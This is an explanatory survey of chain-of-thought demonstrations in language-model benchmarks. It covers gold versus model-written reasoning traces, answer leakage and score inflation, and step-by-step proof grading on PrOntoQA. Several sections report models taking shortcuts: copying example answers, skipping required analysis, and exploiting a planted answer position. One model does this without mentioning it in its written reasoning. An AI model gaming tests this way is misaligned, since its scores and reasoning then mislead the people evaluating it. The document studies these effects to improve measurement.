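# Chain-of-thought demonstrations built from ground-truth reasoning: what they measure and whether they inflate scores

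## What a chain-of-thought demonstration is and where its reasoning comes from

A large language model is a program that continues text. To test one, researchers put a question into a longer text, called the prompt, and grade what the model writes next. On questions that take several steps, such as arithmetic word problems, many models score far better if they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Prompting a model to write these steps is called chain-of-thought prompting. The written steps between a question and its answer are called the *trace*.

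Testers can get a trace in two ways. In *few-shot chain of thought*, the prompt opens with a few solved examples, called *demonstrations*, with the steps written out, and the test question follows in the same layout. In *zero-shot chain of thought*, the prompt has no demonstrations, only an instruction to reason step by step.

The reasoning steps in a demonstration often come from the program that generated the problem, the dataset's own solution, or an expert. A trace from one of these sources is called a *gold trace*, meaning that testers take it as correct and no model wrote it. Reading several gold traces just before answering might raise a model's score above what its own ability warrants.

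### Where the practice came from

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues built prompts from examples that each contained a question, a chain of thought and an answer. They wrote eight of these by hand. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the chain of thought is that the cans hold 6 balls and 5 + 6 = 11. They used the same eight examples for four of the paper's five arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of GSM8K when the examples contained only questions and answers, and 56.9% when they also included the chains of thought. Small models gained little or nothing, and many got worse.

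Wei and colleagues also tested gold traces from GSM8K itself, whose training set includes solutions written by hired contractors. They drew three random sets of eight solutions and used each set to prompt LaMDA, a model with 137 billion parameters. Accuracy on the GSM8K test questions was 12.6%, 12.7% and 12.6%, compared with 6.5% for plain question-and-answer examples and 14.3% for the eight traces Wei and colleagues had originally written. Two more co-authors wrote new traces for the same eight questions, which gave 15.5% and 17.6%. The benchmark's own solutions therefore did slightly worse than the co-authors' traces. Style may be part of the reason, since accuracy fell to 11.1% when the original annotator rewrote the traces in the terse style of GSM8K solutions.

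That result has limits. The sampled examples had at most 60 tokens (word pieces) and two steps, and LaMDA did poorly on these problems with every prompt. More importantly, humans wrote every trace, so the comparison is only between kinds of gold trace.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed the demonstrations in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write its own trace. To get the answer, they then gave the model the question and trace with a second cue, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The same model reached 93.0% and 48.7% with Wei and colleagues' eight demonstrations.

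Demonstrations thus added another 14 points on one benchmark and 8 on the other. Some of that gap may not be inflation, because demonstrations also show the model what sort of question to expect and how to phrase the answer, which is fairly innocent help. Kojima and colleagues found that few-shot performance dropped when the examples and the test used different types of question.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how evaluators moved from few-shot examples to examples with reasoning, and then to questions without examples. Training makes *reasoning models* write long reasoning of their own before answering, so they no longer need an instruction to think step by step.

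### Notation, and what gets scored

Let D = {(x_i, z_i, y_i)} stand for the demonstrations, where x_i is a question, z_i its trace and y_i its answer. After them comes the test question x. The model writes a trace z and then an answer y, with probability

p(z, y | x, D) = p(z | x, D) · p(y | x, z, D).

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, a method for training a model on its own reasoning, use almost the same notation, with r for the trace. Adding up over every trace the model might write gives its overall chance of answering y:

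p(y | x, D) = Σ_z p(z | x, D) · p(y | x, z, D).

In the zero-shot case D is empty.

Demonstrations can change the first factor by making valid steps more likely, or they can change only the second by showing the model how to turn finished steps into an answer of the expected form. The order of the trace and the answer also matters. When Wei and colleagues put the trace after the answer in their demonstrations, LaMDA scored 6.1% on GSM8K, about the same as with no traces.

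Most published scores are *final-answer accuracy*, the share of test questions whose final answer is right, regardless of the trace. *Trace accuracy* is stricter because it counts only questions where the written steps are valid and lead to the answer. In one GSM8K question, 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third of them go swimming and another third go inside to eat. LaMDA calculated 12 for each group and then gave 12 as the number left. The answer is correct, but the trace omits the subtraction. Wei and colleagues found only one or two such cases among 50 correct GSM8K answers. They warned that lucky answers are much more likely on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

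*Answer extraction* is the rule a scoring program uses to find the final answer in the model's output. If the output reads "probably 375 and 376", Kojima and colleagues' program takes 375. This rule and the cue that prompts the model for its answer can affect a score more than anything else. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, text-davinci-002 with no trace scored 12.7% under one answer cue and 54.3% under another. Demonstrations that all end in "The answer is" and a value avoid most of this problem, so some of the improvement they bring may come from formatting.

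*Leakage* is information in the prompt that lets a model reach the answer without doing the reasoning under test. *Inflation* is the part of a score that does not reflect the ability the test is meant to measure. *Faithfulness* is how closely a trace reflects the process that produced the answer.

### Who writes the trace, and who knows the answer

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning with Iterative Demonstration Selection*, sort chain-of-thought methods into those with human-labelled reasoning and those with self-generated reasoning. That split is too coarse for judging a score. It helps more to ask what the writer of the reasoning, whether a person or a model, could see while writing it, such as the correct answer. For example, they class STaR as self-generated, but it starts from a small set of demonstrations with ready-made reasoning and shows the model the answers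 to questions it gets wrong.

A problem generator builds the reasoning steps and the answer from the same rule, so the answer is known from the start. In Zelikman and colleagues' addition task, the trace shows the digits being added column by column from the right, with each carry recorded. GSM-Symbolic, which *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) uses as a test set, produces variants of GSM8K problems from templates that keep the reasoning structure fixed. Generators only work for problems that someone already knows a general way to solve.

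Datasets differ in how their solutions were written. GSM8K's contractors wrote each problem and its solution together, so they had no answer key and worked out the answers themselves.

An expert who writes reasoning for a question with a known answer can argue backwards from that answer, just as a model can. For their commonsense demonstrations, Wei and colleagues picked questions from existing training sets, which come with answers, and wrote reasoning to go with them.

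When a stronger model writes the reasoning, it is usually given only the question. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) used GPT-3.5's solutions to problems from the MathQA dataset as the correct solutions. Such traces may well be right, but they are not gold in the sense used here, even if a paper calls them gold.

A *self-generated trace* comes from the model under test, which again sees only the question, so z_i is a draw from p(z | x_i). Neither the steps nor the final answer is guaranteed to be correct.

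An *answer-filtered trace* is one that an experimenter samples from a model without giving it the correct answer, and keeps only because its final answer is right. Chia, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Paths Optimization*, allow ten attempts per question and drop the question if all ten fail. Filtering therefore favours questions the model can already solve. It also keeps some bad reasoning, because a guess can be right by chance, which Zelikman and colleagues point out happens about 20% of the time on a five-option question.

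An *answer-conditioned trace* is reasoning written by a model that was given the correct answer first. In STaR's example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the prompt marks "grocery cart" with the word CORRECT. The model then writes reasoning that leads to that answer. STaR removes the hint before storing the example, so the stored text doesn't show that the model was given the answer.

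The last two kinds, filtered and hinted traces, are easy to confuse. Filtering keeps traces in proportion to p(z | x_i) · p(y_i | x_i, z), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to p(z | x_i, y_i). The model wrote these traces without seeing the answer, and filtering kept them because they ended at y_i. Zelikman and colleagues use the same expression for their hinted traces, but a model with the answer in its prompt samples from a different distribution. That distribution can favour traces the model would almost never produce without the hint, which is why hints help on questions where filtering keeps no traces.

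In practice, most of these sources are mixed. Chia and colleagues prompt their model with four training questions and the ground-truth reasoning for each before sampling from it. Zelikman and colleagues do much the same with ten examples, and they noticed that keeping those examples in the prompt stopped later traces from drifting from the originals. Ground-truth reasoning can therefore influence model-written traces a good deal.

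### One problem, three traces

Suppose Mina has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5 pens. She has 7 left. The traces below are invented for illustration.

| | Gold | Self-generated | Answer-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer sees | The question and a method known to work | The question | The question and the answer, 7 |
| Trace | 3 × 4 = 12 pens. 12 − 5 = 7. The answer is 7. | Giving away 5 pens uses up one box of 4 and 1 pen from the next. That leaves 3 pens and a full box: 3 + 4 = 7. The answer is 7. | There are 3 boxes with 4 pens each. 3 + 4 = 7, so 7 pens are left. The answer is 7. |
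| Steps | Valid | Valid, by another route | Invalid: the 5 pens never enter |

The third trace is deliberately bad. A model that has seen the answer, 7, could still write the first trace, but 3 + 4 is the shortest way to reach that target. The self-generated trace might also have gone wrong, say with 12 − 5 = 8. An answer filter would have caught that error, but it would pass the third trace. The second and third traces share the sum 3 + 4 = 7, although the 3 is a number of pens in one and a number of boxes in the other.

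### What "ground truth" leaves open

A gold trace is usually one of several valid solutions, so a trace that differs from it can also be valid. Cobbe and colleagues give a problem in which Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The reference solution finds Jeff's share by dividing 100 by 5 and multiplying by 4. One of their models instead set up x + 4x = 100, found x = 20 and also answered 80. Zelikman and colleagues found that their model's GSM8K solutions had the same number of calculation steps as the reference solutions only 53% to 57% of the time.

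A gold trace can also be wrong. For GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues had other contractors re-solve every problem, compared the final answers, and repaired or discarded the problems where they differed. A second round on a smaller subset still found disagreements on 1.7% of problems, and they say more problems may contain subtle errors. Comparing final answers would not catch a faulty step in a solution that still reaches the correct answer.

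Later audits of the test set found similar or higher error rates. *KisMATH* (2025) randomly sampled 1,000 GSM8K test problems, checked those where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the official answer, and found 11 wrong official answers and 9 ambiguous questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, applied a stricter standard. They removed 26 of 300 questions as badly written and relabelled one, 9% in total, although their introduction gives the GSM8K error rate as 5%. One removed question mentions ten stalls of cows at the start but twenty in the second sentence.

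Demonstrations normally come from the training set, which these audits did not cover. If its error rate is also about 2%, eight randomly chosen demonstrations will include at least one faulty example about 15% of the time.

Even carefully hand-picked demonstrations can contain errors. Zelikman and colleagues had to correct a wrong answer in the CommonsenseQA demonstrations they reused from Wei and colleagues, though they doubted that it had affected the earlier scores much.

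### Worked examples and the worked answer

"Giving the model the correct reasoning" can mean two different things. In a demonstration, the correct trace z_i belongs to some other question x_i, and the model still has to produce a trace for x. The phrase can also mean that the prompt contains a correct trace for x itself, in which case p(z | x, D) hardly matters because the model can copy the answer from that trace.

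The second kind of test has legitimate uses. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gives models a student's faulty solution and the gold solution to the same problem, then tests whether they can find the mistake. Models do poorly even with the gold solution in front of them. This test measures the ability to check someone else's work. If a researcher supplied the solution in the same way and reported the result as problem-solving accuracy, the number would not measure how well the model solves problems.

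Demonstrations don't automatically have this defect, as long as the tester keeps the demonstration questions separate from the test questions. Wei and colleagues used two tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, that had no training sets. For these, they used the first ten evaluation examples as demonstrations and scored the model only on the rest.

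## How demonstrations can give answers away, and what inflation means

Demonstrations can help a model in several ways even when testers keep the demonstration questions out of the test. Whether that help inflates a score depends on what the testers want to find out.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, take a rule from psychological testing and apply it to machine learning. On this view a score is neither valid nor invalid in itself. Only the conclusion someone draws from it can be. They write this as

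M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is the extra assumptions and I is the conclusion. Suppose a model solves 80% of some problems after eight demonstrations. To conclude that it could solve them on its own, a tester must assume that the demonstrations supplied no part of the solutions. To conclude that it can follow a method someone has shown it, the tester doesn't need that assumption.

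### Three targets

A tester might want to know any of three things.

*Unaided performance* is how well the model does when a user enters only a question. Few users supply eight worked solutions first, so any improvement the demonstrations cause is inflation.

*Performance after instruction* is what the model can do once someone has explained the task, including the usual method. Worked examples are a normal way to explain a task, so by this measure only help from accidental features of the questions, such as recurring answers, counts as inflation.

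*Path-finding* is the ability to work out which steps lead to the answer. A demonstration can fairly show the model how to lay out its answer, but if it shows a method for the same kind of problem, it gives away part of what the test is meant to measure.

For a target T, the inflation in a score is

I_T = S(D) − S_T,

where S(D) is the score with demonstrations D, and S_T is the score the model would get with only the help that T allows. Testers have to estimate S_T with a control prompt. I_T can also be negative, because demonstrations sometimes mislead.

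Whether a score is inflated depends on what it is meant to measure. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) provides an example from Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. Its demonstrations showed a method that solves every such puzzle: put all the blocks on the table, then build the required stacks from the bottom up. On 261 easy puzzles, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack, GPT-4 solved 3.8% without demonstrations and 51.3% with them. The second score is a fair measure of GPT-4's performance after instruction, but it is badly inflated as a measure of its ability to find a method itself, because the demonstrations supplied the method.

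### Choosing the steps

Gold traces usually leave out dead ends. Whoever writes one includes only the facts that turned out to matter, so the trace shows a series of good choices without the search behind them.

Another of Stechly and colleagues' prompts suggests how much those choices affect scores. It used the same example puzzles, but its traces explained only why each move was legal and what the blocks looked like afterwards, without a general rule for choosing among the legal moves. GPT-4 scored 6.9%, hardly better than the 6.1% it got from solved examples with no traces. Both sets of traces were correct, but GPT-4 scored 44 points higher with the set that included a rule for choosing moves. The gap was 22 points for GPT-4-Turbo and 33 for Claude 3 Opus.

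Demonstrations can also help in less obvious ways. Suppose the last sentence of every demonstration question contains an unnecessary number, and every gold trace ignores it. A model could then learn to ignore the last number in the test question without understanding why. A self-generated trace might try the number before dropping it, which would at least show that the solver has to decide whether to use it.

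### Fixed steps and shared templates

If every demonstration and test question takes three steps in the same order, a model can copy the sequence and stop after the third step without checking whether it has finished, and the test won't reveal this.

Stechly and colleagues' demonstrations used stacks of two or three blocks, while the test stacks had up to twenty. Accuracy fell sharply with every prompt as the stacks grew. Longer problems also offer more chances for small errors, so they tested that explanation separately with arithmetic. Five models correctly answered all 118 single-digit sums that the task could require, but GPT-4-Turbo still failed on long expressions built from them. That weakens the explanation that small errors accumulate, though finding the next operation in a long expression is a separate skill.

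Not every task shows this pattern. When asked whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips, GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes on problems with up to four flips, and its accuracy stayed above 90% until the problems reached 31 flips.

Sharing a template with the test questions does not reliably raise scores much either. Stechly and colleagues also wrote demonstrations that covered only the easy puzzles in the test. With these, GPT-4 scored 59.3%, 8 points more than with the general method. GPT-4-Turbo scored 40.6%, compared with 37.1% for the general method, but Claude 3 Opus did worse, scoring 24.5% compared with 37.1%. They conclude that chain-of-thought prompts help only when they are very specific to the problem, but on these puzzles the general method accounted for most of GPT-4's improvement.

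### Answers a model can repeat

The simplest leak occurs when a demonstration contains an answer that also happens to be right for the test question. Wong, Tennyson and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem while building *CME-SpectrumBench*, a test of how well models analyse simulated data from physics experiments. It has 190 questions, with 38 kinds of question each appearing at five levels of noise or blur. In nearly all of them, the model sees three example datasets with their answers, then a fourth dataset to analyse. In one question, the example answers are 2.71, 15.98 and 8.01 electron-volts.

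In preliminary tests, models sometimes repeated an example's answer without doing any analysis. Wong and colleagues therefore made sure that the test answers did not overlap with the example answers, so that copying one could not raise a score. They want models to learn the method of analysis from the examples, so the method doesn't count as a leak here, though a reusable answer would.

Their fix removes the reward for copying, but a model may still copy, and it then loses points that it might have earned by doing the analysis. The scoring rule also gives partial credit for being close:

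score = γ² / ((x − x₀)² + γ²),

where x is the model's answer, x₀ is the true value and γ is the tolerance, which is 0.003 electron-volts for energies. A copied answer that is off by 0.003 would score 0.5, and one that is off by 0.01 would score about 0.08. With partial credit, then, testers need to keep example answers well away from the true one, and avoiding exact matches is not enough.

Wong and colleagues suspect that models take another shortcut. Some questions should require the model to trace a curve and then calculate something from it, such as a slope. Models often scored higher on these than on questions that asked only for the curve, which suggests that they skipped the tracing. The paper also mentions a more mundane explanation, that a single number is easier to produce than the long list of numbers needed for a curve.

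Small models often copy answers from the examples they are given. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, define a copying error as a wrong answer that matches one of the example answers. In one of their tasks, the model counts the vowels in a word. If the examples are New York with 2 and Lyon with 1, then answering 1 or 2 for Florida is a copying error. When they tested three small models on putting words into lower case, forming plurals and adding "-ing" to verbs, most of the mistakes were copying errors.

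That count leaves out correct copied answers, which are the ones that inflate a score. Suppose a model copies on 20% of questions and a tenth of the copies are correct. The net effect of copying is then 2 percentage points minus whatever the model would have scored by working out all the copied questions. If no example answer is right for any test question, copying can only lower the score.

Models also differ in how readily they give answers that don't appear in the prompt. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tests models on prompts that show some combinations of parts and leave one out, and alters the model's internal record of what the question asked for. When the altered request matched a combination already in the prompt, every model switched to it. When it called for the missing combination, the Pythia models, which copy heavily, rarely produced it, while the others did so on a substantial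 share of prompts. A model can therefore correctly represent what a question asks for and still usually fail to give the answer if it isn't in the prompt.

### Answers in a regular position

In multiple-choice tests, the position of the right answer can give it away. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, measured this with questions that have no real answer. Each question is a string of random words with four random options, one of which is marked correct at random. A model with no leaked information should score about 25%.

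In one experiment, 13 open models were given five demonstrations, with the correct option moved to the same position in the demonstrations and the test question. Some models then scored above 95%, and no model averaged below 40% across the possible positions. When the correct options stayed in their original random order, all the models scored around 25%, so the consistent position accounts for nearly all of the gain.

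The models used the pattern in different ways. GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, referred to the example answers in its reasoning, while Qwen3-8B consistently scored above 50% without mentioning them. A reader who checked only the written reasoning would notice that GPT-OSS used the pattern but not that Qwen3-8B did.

Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters A to D with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the chosen option. The average score fell to 25% for eight of the 13 models. These experiments measure how readily models use a planted pattern, and a benchmark that shuffles its options would not contain one this strong. Relying on a planted pattern can also lower scores. In *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) made A the answer to all 25 demonstrations and B the answer to the test question. Llama 3 8B's score on two-option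 maths questions fell from 36%, which was already worse than guessing, to 6%, but Qwen1.5 7B's rose from 86% to 92%.

### Near-duplicate questions

A demonstration can also closely resemble the test question. For instance, if both come from the same GSM-Symbolic template, the model can copy the solution and change the numbers. In a test of performance after instruction, this similarity is acceptable only if the tester wants to know about that one template.

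Some testers deliberately choose demonstrations similar to each test question by searching the training set for the closest matches. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, using classification tasks, where the answer is a label such as "positive" or "negative" and the demonstrations have no reasoning traces. With these demonstrations, models became much better at picking the right label. Their predictions closely followed the labels of the retrieved examples, and the most common of those labels was often correct. Simply choosing the most common label would therefore have done fairly well without a language model.

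Near-duplicate questions, regular positions and overlapping answers would help the model just as much if it had written correct traces itself. Gold traces can add to the leak mainly through the number and order of their steps and their choice of facts.

### Demonstrations that lower the score

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that few-shot prompts often did worse than zero-shot ones. In their main task, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the questions contain a trap. For example, "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" includes the words "the student waited" but doesn't establish that the student waited.

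Three random demonstrations without traces raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on ordinary questions from 56.7% to 61.7%. On trap questions like this one, where the second sentence does not follow, its accuracy fell from 40.2% to 9.3%. On matching questions where the second sentence does follow, it rose from 67.5% to 96.7%. The two kinds were equally common, so average accuracy barely changed, from 53.9% to 53.0%. These shifts were mostly due to GPT-3.5 starting to answer "yes" nearly every time. GPT-4's accuracy on the trap questions rose instead, from 80.0% to 92.0%.

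Adding traces reduced the damage but did not remove it. On the same trap questions, GPT-3.5 scored 35.3% with zero-shot chain of thought and 22.0% with few-shot, while its score on ordinary questions rose from 64.7% to 71.7%. Llama 2 70B improved on both kinds of question. GPT-4 wrote the traces for these demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't test gold traces.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models picked up biases from the examples. In *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish shortcuts that a model already has from those it acquires from demonstrations, and say that existing shortcuts may make new ones easier to pick up. GPT-3.5 already did poorly on the trap questions with no demonstrations, so the examples probably strengthened a shortcut it already had. A tester who looked only at the ordinary questions would have recorded a 5-point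 improvement.

### Answers the scorer can read

Long and colleagues tried to measure how much of the improvement from demonstrations comes only from answers that the scoring program can read. They ran four models with and without five random demonstrations on nine classification datasets, and sorted the outputs into three groups: answers outside the allowed set of labels, allowed answers in wording the program didn't recognise, and readable answers. They then followed each question from one run to the other. For wording, the improvement is

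(correct answers that became readable − correct answers that became unreadable) / number of questions.

They used the same method to calculate the effect of moving into or out of the allowed set. The remainder was the net number of readable answers that changed from wrong to right.

Staying within the allowed labels and using recognisable wording helped every model on every dataset, and together they accounted for a large part of the total improvement. The remaining effect was small and erratic, and on each dataset it was negative for at least one model. Listing the allowed labels in the instructions worked about as well as giving demonstrations.

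This method probably overstates the effect of formatting, because when an unreadable answer becomes correct, it attributes the whole gain to formatting, even if the demonstration also changed which answer the model chose. The tasks also needed only a label, so the shares may be quite different for long calculations.

An older experiment, reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), separates the effect of showing the possible answers from the effect of pairing questions with their correct answers. The experimenters gave demonstrations either random labels from the allowed set or random English words. With random words instead of random labels, models that predict the answer directly scored another 5 to 16 points lower. Since neither version paired questions with their correct answers, the difference must come largely from seeing what kind of answer to give. That help inflates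 a score meant to measure unaided performance, but it is fair for the other two targets.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 21.1% require a specific output format that can itself be hard for models to produce. It recommends testing that skill separately. *BAIT* (2026), which tests whether models can find passages in news articles that trigger cognitive biases, takes a simpler precaution by keeping its instructions, definitions and output format the same whether the model sees zero, three or ten annotated articles. That removes much of the formatting advantage that examples give, though perhaps not all of it, because the scorer treats unreadable output as empty and examples may still make outputs more readable.

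### An invented example

Suppose a tester tries six set-ups on the same maths questions. The scores below are invented. Every row after the first uses the repaired scoring program.

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot, original scoring program | 62 |
| Zero-shot, answer extraction fixed | 74 |
| Demonstrations with their content masked, so only the layout shows | 74 |
| Gold demonstrations that share the test questions' template | 80 |
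| Gold demonstrations with varied step counts and answers | 77 |
| Self-generated demonstrations for those same varied questions | 78 |

The score rises 18 points with gold demonstrations, from 62 to 80, but 12 of those points come from fixing the scoring program (74 − 62), on questions the model had already answered correctly. Seeing the layout adds nothing (74 − 74). The varied gold demonstrations add 3 points (77 − 74), which the tester can attribute to learning the procedure, and the shared template adds the last 3 (80 − 77).

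As a measure of performance after instruction, the score of 80 is inflated by 3 points, because the procedure is fair help but the template is not. As a measure of path-finding, it is inflated by 6 points. As a measure of unaided performance, it is inflated by 6 points if a person reads the answers, and by 18 if the model's output has to pass through the original program.

To find out whether gold traces inflate scores more than self-generated ones, the tester should compare the gold-trace score of 77 with the self-generated score of 78, because both sets of demonstrations use the same questions. Gold traces show no advantage in that comparison. Comparing 80 with 78 would credit gold traces with a 2-point lead that comes from the template.

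Detecting differences this small requires a large test. With 1,000 questions, each of these scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so 77 and 78 are effectively equal and even the 3-point effects are uncertain. Comparing the results question by question and repeating the test with other demonstrations both help. *BAIT* uses three random draws of examples and compares scores article by article. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

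The split also depends on the order of the experiments. Suppose the tester had tried the gold demonstrations before fixing the scoring program. The model would have copied their standard ending, "The answer is", and the old program could have read it, so the score would already have been 80. Fixing the program afterwards would have added nothing, and the demonstrations would have seemed to deserve all 18 points. The overlap shows up as an interaction:

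80 − 74 − 80 + 62 = −12.

These terms are the scores with both changes, with only the scoring repair, with only the demonstrations, and with neither. The result is −12 because either change alone recovers the same 12 points. Averaging the two orders would credit 6 points to the scoring repair and 12 to the demonstrations, a split that neither experiment produces.

Procedure and template can overlap in the same way, since some questions may become solvable with either kind of help. Blanked-out demonstrations might also confuse the model as much as their layout helps it, in which case the two effects would cancel and give the 0 in this example. The split is therefore approximate even when every score is exact. It is still better to fix the scoring program first, because a misread answer is a fault in the test, not the model.

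## Experiments with computer-generated proofs and paths

When a program generates both a problem and its solution, a tester can check every line of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. The generated solution lists the needed facts in order, so nobody has to judge each step by eye. The program can also produce any number of new problems at a chosen difficulty, using invented words that can't have appeared in the model's training data.

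*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) uses a generator of this kind because problems that need a long search are rare in real data. The generator creates a network of points and arrows. Each point becomes a statement such as "Alice is a cat", and each arrow becomes a rule such as "if Alice is a cat, she is a mammal". Finding a proof therefore means finding a route through the network. The generator then replaces the real words with made-up ones such as "zorbi".

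### How PrOntoQA builds a problem

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a computer-generated test. The generator first creates a small *ontology*, a sequence of three to ten concepts in which each is a subtype of the next. For example, cats are carnivores, and carnivores are mammals. Concepts can also have properties, such as being warm-blooded.

To make a proof, the generator picks a concept at random, states that an individual belongs to it, and moves up the line of concepts until it has taken the required number of steps. Each step uses *modus ponens*. For example, if all cats are carnivores and Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore. A simple grammar then turns everything into English. Half the questions ask about the proof's conclusion, so the answer is "True", and the other half ask about its opposite, so the answer is "False".

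In the paper's main example, the prompt lists seven rules, adds that Fae is a cat, and asks whether it is true that Fae is not herbivorous. The gold trace needs only two of the rules. It goes from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a carnivore", then reaches the conclusion using the rule that carnivores are not herbivorous.

A model could answer that question without any of this reasoning. Only one rule mentions being herbivorous, and its wording matches the question, so the answer must be "True". InstructGPT, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, got almost every label right when this shortcut was available. Saparov and He blocked it with a distractor sentence, which gives the opposite property to an unrelated concept. If the question is whether Sally the cat is a vertebrate, the distractor might be "Every insect is not a vertebrate". A search for the word "vertebrate" then turns up two rules that point in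 opposite directions. (The Fae example has no distractor, presumably to keep it short.)

Each prompt contained eight demonstrations from the same generator, followed by the test question. Saparov and He varied the number of steps (one, three or five), the order of the rules, and whether the concepts were invented, real and correctly related, or real but incorrectly related, as in "All mammals are cats". They ran 48 experiments, usually with 400 questions each.

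### Grading each step

A program uses the same grammar to turn each sentence the model writes back into logic, then checks whether the sentence follows from the given facts and the earlier steps. Saparov and He grade each step in three ways.

*Validity* is whether the step follows. A step is strictly valid if it follows by modus ponens alone, broadly valid if it needs another sound rule, and invalid otherwise. *Atomicity* is whether the step applies just one rule. *Utility* is whether the step belongs to the gold proof. A step that starts from facts in the gold proof but reaches a conclusion outside it counts as misleading, even if that conclusion is true.

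| Step in the Fae problem | Validity | Atomic? | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are carnivores, so Fae is a carnivore | Strict | Yes | Correct |
| Fae is a carnivore, so Fae is a mammal (with the rule stated) | Strict | Yes | Misleading |
| Fae is a carnivore (without stating that cats are carnivores) | Strict | No | Correct |
| Every cat is not herbivorous | Broad | No | Correct |
| Every cat is a mammal | Broad | No | Misleading |
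| Every carnivore is a cat | Invalid | – | – |

Steps like the one in the top row are called *canonical*. The third row shows that the atomicity test is strict, since a model fails it just by not repeating a rule already in the prompt.

A proof counts as correct if an unbroken path of acceptable steps leads to the conclusion, even if the trace also contains errors off that path. Saparov and He use four versions of proof accuracy, which differ in the steps they accept. *Strict* accuracy requires every step on the path to be canonical. *Skip* accuracy also allows correct steps that skip intermediate ones, *broad* accuracy also allows broadly valid steps, and *valid* accuracy allows both.

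### Do right answers come with right proofs?

Across the 48 experiments, final-answer accuracy had little relation to strict or broad proof accuracy. It was much more closely related to skip and valid accuracy, and the relation was closest for the most permissive measure. Saparov and He conclude that final-answer accuracy is a suitable measure of reasoning here, and that strict accuracy may underrate models.

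That conclusion is weaker than it looks. Under the valid measure, their published algorithm accepts a trace that jumps straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is not herbivorous", because the conclusion follows from the rules in the prompt. A model that guessed the conclusion and wrote it down would get credit for a proof whenever the guess was right, so the measure itself produces some of the agreement between answers and proofs. This may also be why they describe a proof accuracy near 50% as chance, which would be an odd description if the measure required a full five-step proof.

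In practice, InstructGPT seldom made such jumps. Only 2.4% of its steps were non-atomic in the five-step experiments with invented concepts. The agreement also depends on the distractors. Without them, the model could get nearly every answer right by matching words. The agreement is also between averages, so it doesn't show that the questions with right answers were the ones with right proofs.

### Sound steps and wrong turns

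In the same five-step experiments, 93.2% of InstructGPT's individual steps were strictly valid, 2.4% broadly valid and 5.9% invalid. (The published figures add up to slightly more than 100%.) But when the rules were listed in the reverse of the order the proof needs, only 54.5% of its proofs passed even the valid measure.

Most failed proofs first went wrong with a true but useless step. In one problem, InstructGPT had to determine whether Alex, a zumpus, is hot. It correctly derived that Alex is a tumpus, a wumpus, an impus and a dumpus. The prompt's rule that every dumpus is not hot would have finished the proof, but InstructGPT instead used the rule that dumpuses are vumpuses and continued through the chain of categories. When the chain ended, it invented a rule, "Numpuses are jompuses", returned to zumpus, and ended with "Alex is feisty. True". The model sometimes returned to the correct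 proof after going wrong, but this became less likely the longer it spent away from it.

The number of steps was fixed within each experiment, so all eight gold traces in the demonstrations were five steps long. A model that had learned this could have stopped after five steps, but InstructGPT took ten. A shared step count could leak the length of the solution, but this model didn't reliably use it.

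The order of the rules was a bigger hint. When the rules appear in the same order as the proof steps, a model can find each next step by reading on. Reversing the order made little difference on short proofs but lowered scores on longer ones. This hint is in the test question itself, so a model would have it whatever demonstrations it had seen.

### Demonstrations that include the search

Saparov and He tested whether it matters that gold traces leave out dead ends. They wrote demonstrations that follow a depth-first search, in which the trace takes one branch, backs out if it fails, and tries another. These traces are as correct as the direct proofs, but they also show how to recover from a wrong branch.

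Proof accuracy was 55% with the search demonstrations and 54.5% with the direct proofs. The search version used only 100 questions, so the difference has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, and the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Still, the results show no sign that InstructGPT's score depended on demonstrations containing only successful paths, or that demonstrations that included the search improved its planning.

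Sampling more proofs didn't help much either. Saparov and He drew 40 traces per question and chose the proof with the highest combined probability, which gave 56%. On some questions the model gave wrong proofs a higher probability than the right one, so a wider search for likely text would not have fixed those errors.

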